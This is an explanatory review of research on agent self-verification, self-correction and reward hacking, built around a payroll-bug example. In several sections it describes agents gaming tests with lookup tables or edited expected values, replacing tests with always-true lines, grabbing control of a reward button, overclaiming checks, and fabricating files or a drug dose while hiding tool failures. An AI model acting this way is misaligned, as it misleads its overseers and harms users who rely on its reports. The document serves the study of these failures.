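# How an agent's ability to observe its own effects shapes self-correction and reward hacking

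## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps and receives observations in between. A coding agent, for instance, edits files, runs commands and reads their output. Developers now give such agents long tasks and seldom follow each step, so the agent's own report often becomes the main record of what it changed, as Yang, He and colleagues note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). The agent may report a success it did not achieve, or it may pass the final check without doing the task. One proposed remedy is to connect agents more closely to the consequences of their actions. The question is whether agents that can observe those consequences verify their work more honestly, and game their tasks less, than agents whose scores come from stand-in measures they can see.

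### A tax calculation

A company's payroll program should withhold 10% of the first £10,000 of an employee's income and 20% of everything above it. Because of a bug, the program applies the 20% rate to the whole amount once income passes £10,000, so an employee on £15,000 has £3,000 withheld instead of £2,000. The company asks a coding agent to fix the calculation. The agent can run the program on any income it chooses. It can also read and run four tests in the project folder, called visible tests. The company has ten more tests, called held-out tests, which are based on real employees' records and which the agent cannot access.

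Every edit or command is an action. An effect is a change that an action makes in the environment, whether or not the agent ever observes it. An observation is anything that reaches the agent from the environment, such as a printed amount, a test result or a screenshot. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes agents in similar terms and adds the policy, the rule that turns the history of actions and observations so far into probabilities for the next action. In the payroll case, the agent observes some effects right away. It changes the formula, runs the program at £15,000 and reads £2,000. It never observes others, such as next month's payslips, which go out long after it has stopped working.

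The true objective is what the person who set the task wants, here the right deduction for every employee. Nobody can score that directly on the day of the fix, so the company scores the agent on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the share of visible tests that pass. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives two reasons why developers use proxies. The true objective may be achieved too rarely to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, an agent that earned reward only for completing the game would almost never earn any. The true objective may also be too hard to specify, as with a suitably polite tone of conversation. The choice of proxy matters most under reinforcement learning, because that kind of training uses the score as a reward and makes any action followed by higher reward more likely.

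Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails the true objective. The payroll agent could do it by writing a small table with the right answers to the four visible tests and leaving the broken formula in place for everyone else. It could also open the test file and change the expected deduction at £15,000 from £2,000 to £3,000. That would be reward tampering, which is reward hacking that changes the scoring process or its inputs. Leike and colleagues distinguish tampering from exploiting a badly specified reward because the remedy for a bad specification is a more accurate reward, while the remedy for tampering is better protected software and hardware. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of hacking and describes the line between them as imprecise, since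 a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour.

In self-verification, the agent checks whether its work meets the task, and in self-correction, it finds and repairs an error in that work. The agent does both if it runs the program at £15,000, still gets £3,000, discovers that it has edited an unused copy of the file, and edits the right one. Running the visible tests is also self-verification, although it checks the work only against the proxy.

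### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues give an exact definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. Two reward functions, with values J₁ and J₂, are hackable relative to an environment and a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If we take J₁ as the proxy and J₂ as the true objective, π′ scores higher than π on the proxy but lower on the true objective. Two patches for the payroll program show how this happens.

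| Patch | Visible tests passed (proxy) | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A: looks up the four visible answers, keeps the broken formula otherwise | 4 of 4 | 2 of 10 |
| B: applies both rates correctly, but rounds to whole pounds | 3 of 4 | 9 of 10 |

Patch A gets two held-out cases right because those employees earn less than £10,000, where the old formula was already correct. In each set, Patch B fails only the test that expects an amount with pence. On the visible tests, which are the proxy, A beats B by 1.00 to 0.75. If the held-out pass rate stands for the true objective, B beats A by 0.9 to 0.2. The proxy is therefore hackable, and training on it would favour the worse patch.

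Whether a proxy is hackable depends a good deal on which policies are available to the agent. If the agent could adjust the formula but not write a lookup table, patch A would be unavailable and this reversal would not occur. Skalse and colleagues illustrate how delicate unhackability is with a robot that cleans three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic (true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2).

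Once the set includes every policy that mixes actions at random, almost nothing is safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only unhackable pairs left are trivial ones, in which the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so it is linear in those frequencies. Random mixing lets a policy shift the frequencies slightly in any feasible direction, and two linear scores that do not line up always leave some direction that raises one and lowers the other. (For a finite set of policies, by contrast, some non-trivial unhackable pair always exists.)

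So nearly every test suite is hackable in this sense. The definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists. Experiments are needed to show whether any agent would find the exploit or any training process would move towards it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) turns the definition into a measurement for coding agents by subtracting the held-out pass rate from the visible one. Its visible tests exercise each feature alone, while its held-out tests combine the same features without adding requirements beyond the specification. On this measure, patch A has a gap of 0.8 and patch B a gap of −0.15.

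A positive gap does not show that the agent meant to game the tests. An agent that repaired the formula in good faith but missed a case that only the held-out tests cover would also produce one. Held-out tests are themselves a proxy, though usually a better one, because the agent cannot fit its work to them.

### What the agent sees and what the judge sees

Giving an agent "more feedback" can mean giving it more information about its effects or about how it is scored. Both are separate from the information available to whoever judges the work. The table states each of the three as a question.

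| Does the agent see its effects? | Does the agent see how the judge scores it? | What does the judge see? | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agent's account | The agent edits the formula but cannot run it; a reviewer reads its summary. |
| Yes | No | The agent's account | The agent runs the program on sample incomes; a language model rates its messages and edits. |
| Yes | No | The outcome | The agent runs the program; the company runs the held-out tests on the result. |
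| Yes | Yes | A narrow part of the outcome | The agent runs the program and reads the four visible tests; the company runs only those four. |
| No | Yes | A narrow part of the outcome | The agent reads the four tests but cannot run anything; the company runs those four. |
| Yes | Yes | The agent's account | The agent runs the program and knows that the reviewer looks for the words "all tests pass". |

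The third column uses a distinction from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). The transcript is the complete record of an attempt, and the outcome is the final state of the environment. If a flight-booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A transcript judge is an evaluator that is given only the agent's messages, actions and files. An outcome judge measures the resulting state of the world without relying on the agent's account.

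The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains that the difference matters for training because a logged summary can diverge from what ran, so a reward that depends on the summary can credit work the agent did not do. Outcome judges have weaknesses too. In the fourth row of the table, the company measures the finished program, and patch A still gets full marks. An outcome measurement can also go out of date. The survey's example is an answer that is judged correct because it matches a stored copy of the web, though it is no longer true.

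Experiments often change several of these things together, which makes their results hard to interpret. For example, an agent with access to a test suite can learn from failing tests where its work is wrong, but it can also learn what the judge will count and use that to cheat on the visible tests. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) uses a cleaner design that holds the agent fixed and varies only the kind of information that reaches the evaluator.

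### Ability, honesty and incentive

Suppose the payroll fix has failed, but the agent's closing message says the deductions are now right. One agent might have run the program at £8,000 and seen the correct deduction of £800, which the broken formula also gives. It reported its conclusion faithfully, but its check could not have revealed the error. Another might have run the program at £15,000, seen the wrong deduction of £3,000, and written the same message anyway. A third might never have run the program because its training never rewarded checking. More observation could help the first agent, but it is much less clear what it would do for the other two.

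*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines the difference between inaccuracy and lying for language models. A model is inaccurate if what it believes is false. It lies if it states something other than what it believes and intends the listener to accept the statement. A more capable model can therefore look more honest merely because it is right more often. To avoid the dispute over whether models believe anything in the human sense, Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pressures it to say otherwise.

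Agents leave a record of what they did, so their reports can be checked without knowing what they believe. Overclaiming means reporting work or checks that the agent did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by comparing the agent's final response with its transcript, without inferring intent or judging the quality of the work. False success means claiming to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows otherwise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) contrasts it with honest failure, where the agent acknowledges that it could not complete the task.

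Overclaiming and false success can occur separately. An agent might write patch B, try it on a few round incomes and announce that the calculation is fixed when some deductions are still wrong by a few pence. That is a false success, but the agent has not overclaimed, because it has not claimed to have run any check it skipped. An agent that writes a perfect patch and claims to have run all four tests after running one has overclaimed, even though the patch works. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately.

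The ability to verify depends on the task as well as the agent. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. This is true of the payroll fix, where anyone with a calculator can check a given employee's pay. But some tasks are harder to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test.

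Incentives can separately affect how an agent checks its work and how it reports the results. A reward for passing tests gives the agent a reason to run them, while a reward that depends on a reviewer's impression gives it a reason to make the work sound finished. OpenAI has proposed training models to produce a second output, a "confession", whose reward depends only on honesty. This separates the incentive to admit a shortcut from the incentive to do well at the task.

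### The argument

The idea that an AI system should check itself is older than language models. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that a system can build and maintain knowledge only so far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find the errors, which limits the system to what people can monitor. The main difficulty is that a system's checking is only as good as the standard it checks against, as one of Sutton's examples shows. The chess computer Deep Blue verified its choice of move by searching through the positions that would follow, but its human designers supplied the function that scored those positions, and Deep Blue never assessed that function.

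Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply the idea to rewards. They object to human prejudgement, in which a rater approves an action before anyone has seen its consequences, as when an expert judges a cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake. They prefer grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating the cake and reporting how it tasted.

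Their case is mostly about performance, since human raters cannot reward strategies they fail to appreciate. But they also claim safety benefits. An agent that observes its surroundings could notice that its behaviour is causing concern and change it, and users could gradually correct a misaligned reward. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

Silver and Sutton do not directly discuss honest reporting. Deriving a claim about verification and reward hacking from their position requires four premises.

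1. The effects that matter reach the agent's observations.
2. The agent recognises errors in what it observes and repairs them.
3. The agent reports what it found.
4. The reward agrees with those effects.

Agents that observe the real consequences of their actions verify their work more honestly and hack their rewards less than agents scored on proxies they can see.

The section "Effects an agent cannot observe" covers premise 1. The payroll agent sees printed amounts but never a payslip, and Leike and colleagues mention harder cases, such as the delayed effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. "Finding and repairing one's own errors" tests premise 2. Observation alone does not settle that premise, because an agent that has misread the tax rule will think the £3,000 on the screen is correct. "Whether agents report what they observed" tests premise 3. An agent that has read £3,000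 can use that knowledge either to admit the failure or to leave it out of its report.

Premise 4 is probably the argument's weakest point. In *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that Silver and Sutton's plan leaves specification gaming unsolved. He gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for passing unit tests and can collect the reward by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "True". In the discussion of that post, he adds a simpler case, in which an agent earns reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The signal comes from the environment and the agent observes it perfectly, but the agent will probably end up wanting the button pressed, and will seize control of it if it can.

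Silver and Sutton answer that user feedback can revise the reward before much harm is done. Byrnes agrees that developers can patch rewards this way for now, but expects this to fail once agents plan well enough to anticipate the patch. The section "What better observation does when the reward is flawed" covers this dispute, with a numerical example in which an agent that sees more does worse on the true objective. "Judges that see the outcome and judges that see only the agent's account" examines the same premise by varying the judge, and "Agents that can see how they are scored" does so by varying what the agent knows about the scoring.

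The premises also depend on one another. If the company's reward comes from a transcript judge that gives higher scores to confident endings, an agent that writes "the program still withholds £3,000" is scored lower for its honesty, and a failure of premise 4 causes a failure of premise 3. Training can amplify such interactions over many attempts, so "Agents that learn from the outcomes they observe" tests the four premises together.

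## Effects an agent cannot observe

The argument first assumes that the agent can observe the effects that matter. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems using sensor readings, has a precise version of this condition. A state is observable if it can be recovered from the system's known inputs and its outputs over time.

A cart rolls along a straight track at a constant speed. Its state consists of its starting position p, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. A sensor that measures position once a second outputs p and then p + v. Subtracting the first reading from the second gives v, so two readings recover the whole state. If the sensor is a speedometer instead, every reading is v. The readings are then the same whether the cart started at 0 metres or at 100, so no analysis of them can reveal where it began. Observability is therefore a property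 of the system and its sensors.

### Why no check can separate identical observations

Unlike a fixed sensor, an agent chooses where to look. Two states are therefore indistinguishable to an agent if every sequence of actions available to it leads to the same observations in both. (Where chance plays a part, the observations must have the same probabilities.)

Suppose the payroll agent has repaired the formula in its project folder, but a separate server calculates the real deductions. Either the server has loaded the repaired file (the good state, g), or it is still running an old copy (the bad state, b). The agent has no access to the server, and nothing in the folder depends on the server's state. The limit on what the agent can verify follows in four steps.

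1. Let h be the full record of the agent's actions and observations. Because the two states are indistinguishable, P(h | g) = P(h | b) for every possible record, however the agent chooses its actions.
2. A check is any rule that turns the record into a verdict, whether by running tests, rereading the code or reasoning for hours. Write c(h) for the probability that the check passes the work after record h.
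3. The check passes good work with probability Σ c(h) P(h | g) and bad work with probability Σ c(h) P(h | b), where both sums run over all possible records.
4. By step 1, the two sums are equal term by term, so the check passes good and bad work equally often.

If an agent can see the folder it updates but not whether the server loads the new files, a check that passes 95% of successful updates will also pass 95% of failed ones, and a stricter check will reject more of both. The agent can still use background knowledge. If it knows the server loads new files nine times out of ten, it should be 90% confident that an update worked, but no test it runs in the folder should change that confidence. The same limit applies to an evaluator that can observe only part of the result.

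In practice, a bad state often leaves a faint trace. Suppose the server emails the agent a warning on 10% of the days it runs an old copy, and never otherwise. If the days are independent, the agent detects 10% of failures by waiting one day and 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) by waiting ten. Waiting helps because each day can bring new evidence, whereas rerunning the same tests in the folder brings none. What the agent can detect also depends on the actions available to it. If the company adds a command that prints the version of the file on the server, the agent can check for an old copy with one call.

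### Inaccessible, delayed, costly and counterfactual effects

Some effects occur in systems the agent cannot query, such as the server. Companies often have good reasons to withhold access. For example, an agent that can open a live payroll database might leak salaries or damage records.

Other effects come too late for the agent to observe. Its repair might hard-code the £10,000 threshold, in which case every deduction would be right until the government changes the threshold the following April. The agent could predict this problem by rereading its code, but the prediction depends on what it already believes about the tax system, so it offers little protection if those beliefs are wrong.

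Sometimes the agent could observe an effect, but only at a high cost. Say the company has 20,000 employees, and a clerk needs ten minutes to compare one payslip with the personnel records. If a fault affects one employee in a hundred, a random sample of 100 payslips misses it 37% of the time. A sample of 300 reduces that to about 5%, but takes 50 hours of the clerk's time. (Cost is not the only reason for not looking: Smyth and colleagues found that agents often left files unread that they could easily have opened.)

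METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported a related pattern in May 2026 among agents working inside AI companies. According to the summary in METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as in reimplementing software, finding vulnerabilities or optimising code. They are significantly weaker when success is hard to verify.

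One possible explanation is that agents on hard-to-verify tasks cannot tell whether they are on the right track. Another is that developers have trained them less on such tasks, because results that are hard to measure are hard to reward. METR's finding is consistent with both. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched METR's transcripts for properties of tasks that might explain why agents are so much stronger at some than at others. It found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, but attributed this mostly to its method and data.

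Finally, some effects can only be measured by comparison with something that never happened. Suppose the agent emails all employees a reminder to check their tax codes, and payroll queries fall from 400 a month to 250. The agent can count the queries but can't tell how much of the fall the reminder caused, because queries might have fallen anyway after the end of the tax year, and it can't observe the same month without the reminder.

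An experiment can recover part of the missing comparison. If the agent reminds a random half of the employees, the difference between the halves estimates the reminder's average effect, but the agent still cannot observe the effect on each person. Suppose 50% of employees in each half check their codes. The reminder may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have prompted a quarter of employees to check and put off another quarter who would otherwise have done so. Both possibilities produce the same data, so they are indistinguishable in the sense above.

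### Tools that fail silently

Most of an agent's observations come through tools, and a tool can return a wrong answer that looks right. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. Eleven of them accepted a request containing at least one kind of plausible mistake and returned no error. For example, some ignored a filter if its name was misspelt, so an agent asking for a narrow set of records would get a much wider one.

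Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice such faults. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, with one fault inserted into a tool's response. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others changed the content but kept the format, for instance by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they spotted the wrong value.

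These faults could be distinguished from normal operation. Each occurred only once and later calls worked normally, so checking again would often have exposed the discrepancy. Yet adding an instruction to check each result did not improve detection, and the reasoning versions of the models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. The models were small or old by current standards (Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were among them), so the rates may not hold for the best current agents. But *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar mechanism. Between 6% and 26% of runs with tool faults ended in a confident fabrication because the agent accepted faulty data when it first received it, before any retry.

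Warnings often fail to prevent wrong answers. In the API study, agents often mentioned a warning and lowered their stated confidence but still gave a number, and 70.1% of answers after a warning were wrong. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut the share of wrong answers to 18.2%. The study also tested a guard called SilentGuard, with faults present in a quarter of cases. Agents with the guard answered 67% of tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 24.6% without the guard. The guard reduced errors by abstaining, because detecting bad data does not supply the correct data.

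### Errors of perception

An agent that works from screenshots or photographs can misread an effect that is visible in them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%.

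The 73% does not describe AI errors in general, because images accompany 58% of the benchmark's questions and every question had already caused some model to fail. Another limitation is that an AI judge assigned the causes, although a second judge agreed with it in 84% of cases. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed first attempts at intuitive visual questions and attributed a smaller majority, 53%, to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

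Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high and low reasoning effort and measured how often it answered every question in a group correctly, with four attempts at each of four variants.

| Type of question | High effort | Low effort | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 97.5% | 55.1% | 42.4 points |
| Vision | 69.9% | 66.8% | 3.1 points |

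This is likely because the model reasons about what it has already extracted from the image. If it has registered only six of the seven keys on a ring, thinking longer will not reveal the seventh. The models in this test had no tools, so they could not crop or enlarge the picture. An agent that can do so can gather new observations instead of just thinking longer.

People showed the opposite pattern on the candidate questions for the benchmark, with their highest accuracy on vision (84%) and their lowest on mathematics and algorithms (76%). A human reviewer may therefore be especially useful for checking how an agent has interpreted visual input.

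Models' perception is also improving quickly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported that the best model it tested, GPT-5.5, solved only 10.6% of tasks that require looking back and forth across an image, while people solved 96.1%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on every attempt for 90.2% of the vision groups in *Humanity's First Exam*. Models may already be better than people at some spatial judgements. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% on questions about whether objects lie within a given distance and people scored 71.3%, though they answered different subsets of the questions.

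### What agents do when they cannot see

In the experiments that follow, the obstacle is usually obvious because the image is missing or the tool returns an error. Although the agent cannot observe the answer, it can notice that something is missing and tell the user.

The GPT-5 system card, a safety report that OpenAI published in August 2025, describes an early test of this kind. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. When every browsing tool was broken, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and disabled tools, and had rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete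 them.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that the missing-image rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 to 88.8% for GPT-5.2 when the prompt set strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". With lenient requirements, it rose from 34.1% to 54%. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing following the instruction over declining to answer. Over the same period, deception in ordinary traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so the missing-image result is a poor guide to the model's overall honesty.

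Other companies' models behaved similarly. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with questions about images that were never supplied, across 20 subject areas. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard visual benchmarks, they kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without any images, because the wording of the questions revealed so much about the answers. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image.

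*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes this behaviour to the training data. The images are never missing, and a model can guess many of the answers from the text. A model that ignores the image therefore achieves nearly as low a training loss as one that uses it. More data of the same kind cannot separate the two models, but examples with missing images could.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, extended the question to agents that take actions. They gave 11 models 200 tasks obstructed by a broken tool, a missing file or an unhelpful document. The instructions did not explicitly pressure the agent to hide a failure. An AI judge compared the agent's final response with the task and counted the agent as honest if the response gave any hint that its content was made up.

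| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| File lacks the needed information | Answers without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| File unreadable, similarly named decoy nearby | Uses the decoy without saying so | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| No download tool | Does not report the failed download | 72.1% | 72.5% |
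| No download tool | Fabricates the file | 22.3% | 5.0% |
| File does not exist online | Does not report the failure | 60.7% | 0% |
| File does not exist online | Fabricates the file | 45.0% | 0% |

One agent looking for the dose of a blood thinner logged "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose. Some agents wrote an entire document, saved it under the requested filename and analysed it as though they had downloaded it.

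GPT-5 was flawless when the file did not exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on infeasible tasks. But it was no better than average at admitting that it could not open a file. It seems to have learned from the training to admit some kinds of failure, but not failure in general.

Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format cut unreported failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in the three models that Guo and colleagues studied further. Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems cut concealment by 33 to 48 points, but concealment remained in at least a quarter of cases for every model.

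### Which limits better sensors would remove

Better sensors would help most where the information exists but the agent lacks a reliable way to get it. Read-only access to the payroll server would let the agent see the old file, and a tool for enlarging screenshots would prevent some misreadings. To detect silent tool faults, the agent needs a second source that fails independently of the first, since an API that ignores a misspelt filter will ignore it again on the next call. If measurements took less effort, the agent could check more payslips, although any sample of practical size would still miss rare faults.

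No sensor can register a delayed effect until it happens. The company could run the agent again in April, or simulate next year's payroll now. A simulation gives a result sooner, but it is a proxy and will miss any change in the tax rules that its designers did not foresee. Counterfactual effects are even harder to observe, because no instrument can measure what would have happened without the agent's action. Randomised experiments can estimate only average effects, and only where the agent can withhold the action from some people.

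The agents that answered questions about absent images or invented files already had the observation they needed, an empty attachment or an error message, so more sensors would do little to help them. They gave fewer false answers when they were allowed to leave a question unanswered, when output formats were looser and, for some obstacles, when training rewarded them for admitting failure.

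## Finding and repairing one's own errors

An agent that observes an effect must still recognise any error and repair it, as premise 2 assumes. Researchers first tested this on language models that could observe only their own answers, and the results help explain where agents go wrong today.

### Rereading an answer without new information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to improve an answer without outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. After two rounds of review, accuracy was lower for all four models on every benchmark tested. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions.

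Some arithmetic shows how a review can do harm. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the share of correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)f − as,

so a review helps only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). At GPT-3.5's starting accuracy of 75.9% on the mathematics problems, the model has to fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At GPT-4's 95.5%, the ratio is 21. A better model has less to gain from changing its answers and more to lose, so it needs to be very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not do this.

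Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced several of these to oracle labels, where the experimenters used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With oracle labels, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the mathematics problems. The labels set s to zero in the formula above, because they prevent the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, as it could if it were working alone.

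Having several copies of a model criticise one another did not solve the problem either. With nine responses for each method, debate reached 83.0% accuracy on the same problems, while a simple majority vote reached 88.2%.

### Feedback from tools

Other methods from the same period gave the model something new to look at. Self-Debug runs the code that the model has written and has the model revise it in light of the result. CRITIC lets the model check its answer with a code interpreter or a web search. In Reflexion, the model writes a comment on what went wrong in a failed attempt and uses it in the next one, with feedback from a game or a code interpreter. (Reflexion's gains on question answering are a different matter, since they relied on oracle labels.)

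*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists CRITIC with tools among the methods that use external information, and CRITIC without tools among the negative results. The survey found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves through prompting alone on general tasks. It found that self-correction did work when reliable external feedback was available, and when developers had trained models for correction on a large amount of data. Prompting alone could also work on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answer splits into parts that the model can check separately.

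Kamoi and colleagues also explain why the literature seemed so contradictory. Some experiments started from a needlessly poor first answer. For example, if a method searches the web only during correction, part of its gain comes from a search the model could have done for its first answer. A fair test starts from the best answer the model can produce with the same resources. Experiments with execution feedback usually meet this standard, because the feedback generally isn't available until the model has written a program.

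The survey identifies feedback as the bottleneck. This supports a modest version of premise 2, namely that observation helps self-correction when it gives the model reliable information it did not have when it answered.

### Training a model to correct itself

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that improves intrinsic self-correction. On MATH, a set of math problems, the trained model's second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. The rate at which it turned correct answers into wrong ones changed more, falling from 15.8% to 1.4%, so much of what the model learned was to leave correct answers alone.

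The method trains a model on its own attempts. A model trained instead on prepared pairs of wrong and corrected answers repaired a fixed set of faulty programs almost as well, but the training made it worse at correcting its own programs. Repairing a given mistake therefore seems to be a different skill from correcting the mistakes one tends to make.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued to reason. Even models without special training in long reasoning did this, so the ability probably existed before developers began to amplify it. But a planted error may clash with what the model would otherwise have written, which could make it easier to spot than an error that comes from the model's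 own misunderstanding.

### What terminal agents catch

By 2026, these studies typically tested agents that can run commands and read the results. An agent's final success rate is a poor measure of how well it checks its work, because its first solution may already have been correct. To separate initial correctness from checking, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, determined whether each agent's first complete solution was correct before the agent began checking it.

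Luo and colleagues ran ten models three times on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Three AI judges read the record of each run and marked where the agent first had a complete solution. The judges also classified the agent's first round of checks as exposing an error, exposing none, or giving no usable result. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the benchmark's official tests, without showing the agent the outcome.

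One task was to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent, GLM-5.2, filled in the missing steps and compiled the file. Coq rejected a step in which the agent had applied an assumption in the wrong direction. The agent rewrote the step, compiled the file again and stopped. This is the process premise 2 describes, and it worked because Coq checks everything a correct proof requires, whereas for most tasks the agent has to devise the check itself.

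The agents checked 99.53% of their first solutions, although their instructions did not tell them to. But they exposed only 61.43% of the wrong solutions this way, and repaired only 49.36% of the ones they exposed. The table gives figures for five of the models.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were correct | Detected errors repaired | Final success |
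|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

Continuing to work after the first solution raised average success from 31.9% to 57.3%, whereas Huang and colleagues saw declines. This contrast fits Kamoi and colleagues' view that outside feedback is what matters, but the models and tasks also differed, so feedback may not explain all of it.

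Stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors but repaired far more of the ones they detected. They had probably already avoided the obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors were subtler, and their lower detection rates do not show that they are worse at checking. Across the ten models, repair rate and final success were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.98), but this is weak evidence that repair skill drives success, because repairs count towards final success and both measures depend on general ability.

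The 61% figure also needs care, because the judges counted an error as detected if a check's output contradicted the task, even if the agent at first overlooked it. Some of the "failed repairs" may therefore be errors the agent didn't notice. The judges also classified only the first round of checks, and agents probably caught more errors later. For GPT-5.5, detected and repaired errors account for about 19 points of a 29-point rise in success, so in roughly one run in ten it must have fixed a wrong solution that its first checks had not exposed.

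### What a passing check is worth

When a check exposed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but when it exposed none, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time. Although correct solutions passed 90.25% of the time, the second figure is much lower because most first solutions were wrong.

In an example set of 100 first solutions, 31 are correct, which is close to the measured average. About 90% of the correct solutions and about 39% of the wrong ones pass.

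| | Check exposes no error | Check exposes an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Wrong solutions | 27 | 42 | 69 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

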